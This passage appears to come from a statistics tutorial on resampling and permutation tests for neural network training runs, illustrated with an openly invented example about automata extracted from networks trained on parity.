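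Tieman and Markou resampled models in this way, and the same method works for training runs:

1. Draw 20 runs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average over all pairs in the new set.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

A run drawn twice forms a pair with itself, which would count as perfect agreement. With 20 runs, about 5% of pairs are self-pairs. The researcher can leave them out or replace each with a randomly chosen pair of different runs, a proposal described in *Network Data* (2019).

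The test strings are also a sample. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) resample seeds and test examples together. They trained 25 versions of the language model BERT with different seeds. The original BERT did better than all 25 on one benchmark and worse than all 25 on another, though small differences in training may have contributed. A result that is accurate for one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to what the training procedure usually produces.

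### Comparing hyperparameter settings

If two settings have 20 runs each, there are 190 pairs of runs within each setting and 400 pairs between them. Comparing these pairs shows whether runs from different settings differ more than runs from the same setting. If the average variation of information is 1 bit both within and between settings, the choice of setting has no visible effect on the partitions, even though they vary a lot from run to run.

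Shuffling the setting labels tests whether a difference between settings could be due to chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the 40 runs to the two settings, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The researcher has to reassign whole runs, because shuffling the labels of pairs would again treat the pairs as independent.

Some comparisons can use matched runs. To study the scale of the initial weights, for example, a researcher can draw one set of random weights and multiply it by two different factors. Sellam and colleagues call this a paired design, and it removes some of the variation between seeds. Networks of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so they need an unpaired comparison and usually more runs.

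### An invented example

The following results are invented. A researcher trains tanh networks on parity in three hyperparameter settings, with a different seed for each of the 60 runs. An automaton extracted from a network counts as reliable if it matches the network on long strings and repeated extraction gives the same partition.

| | 20 units, standard initial weights | 100 units, standard initial weights | 100 units, small initial weights |
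|---|---|---|---|
| Runs trained | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Learned the training strings | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Gave a reliable automaton | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Behaviourally equivalent to parity | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Same partition as A | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Same partition as B | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Same partition as C | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Average variation of information between runs (bits) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

All 14 successful small networks share the minimal automaton, but with so few, the exception rate among successful runs could be as high as 19%. Of the 100-unit networks with standard initial weights, one learned the wrong language despite fitting the training strings. Another three gave no reliable automaton, so the number that compute parity could be from 16 to 19.

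The partitions vary within every setting. Among the 16 large networks that have standard initial weights and are equivalent to parity, only 47 of the 120 pairs have the same partition. Comparing only the minimised automata would not reveal this variation.

Network size has no visible effect on the partitions. With standard initial weights, the variation of information between a small and a large network averages 0.90 bits, slightly less than the average of the values for small-small and large-large pairs (0.94 bits). There are too few runs to rule out a modest effect.

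The scale of the initial weights seems to matter. Two large networks differ by 0.84 bits on average when their scales differ, and by 0.71 bits when their scales match, averaged over the two settings. The effect is clearer in the number of networks with the two-state partition, which is 14 of 20 with small initial weights and 2 of 16 with standard ones. For a comparison planned in advance, randomly shuffling the setting labels would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction only about once in 1,500 shuffles.

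This result would be weakest if all three networks without reliable automata had the two-state partition. The comparison would then be 14 of 20 against 5 of 19, and a difference at least that large would still appear in only about one in 130 shuffles.
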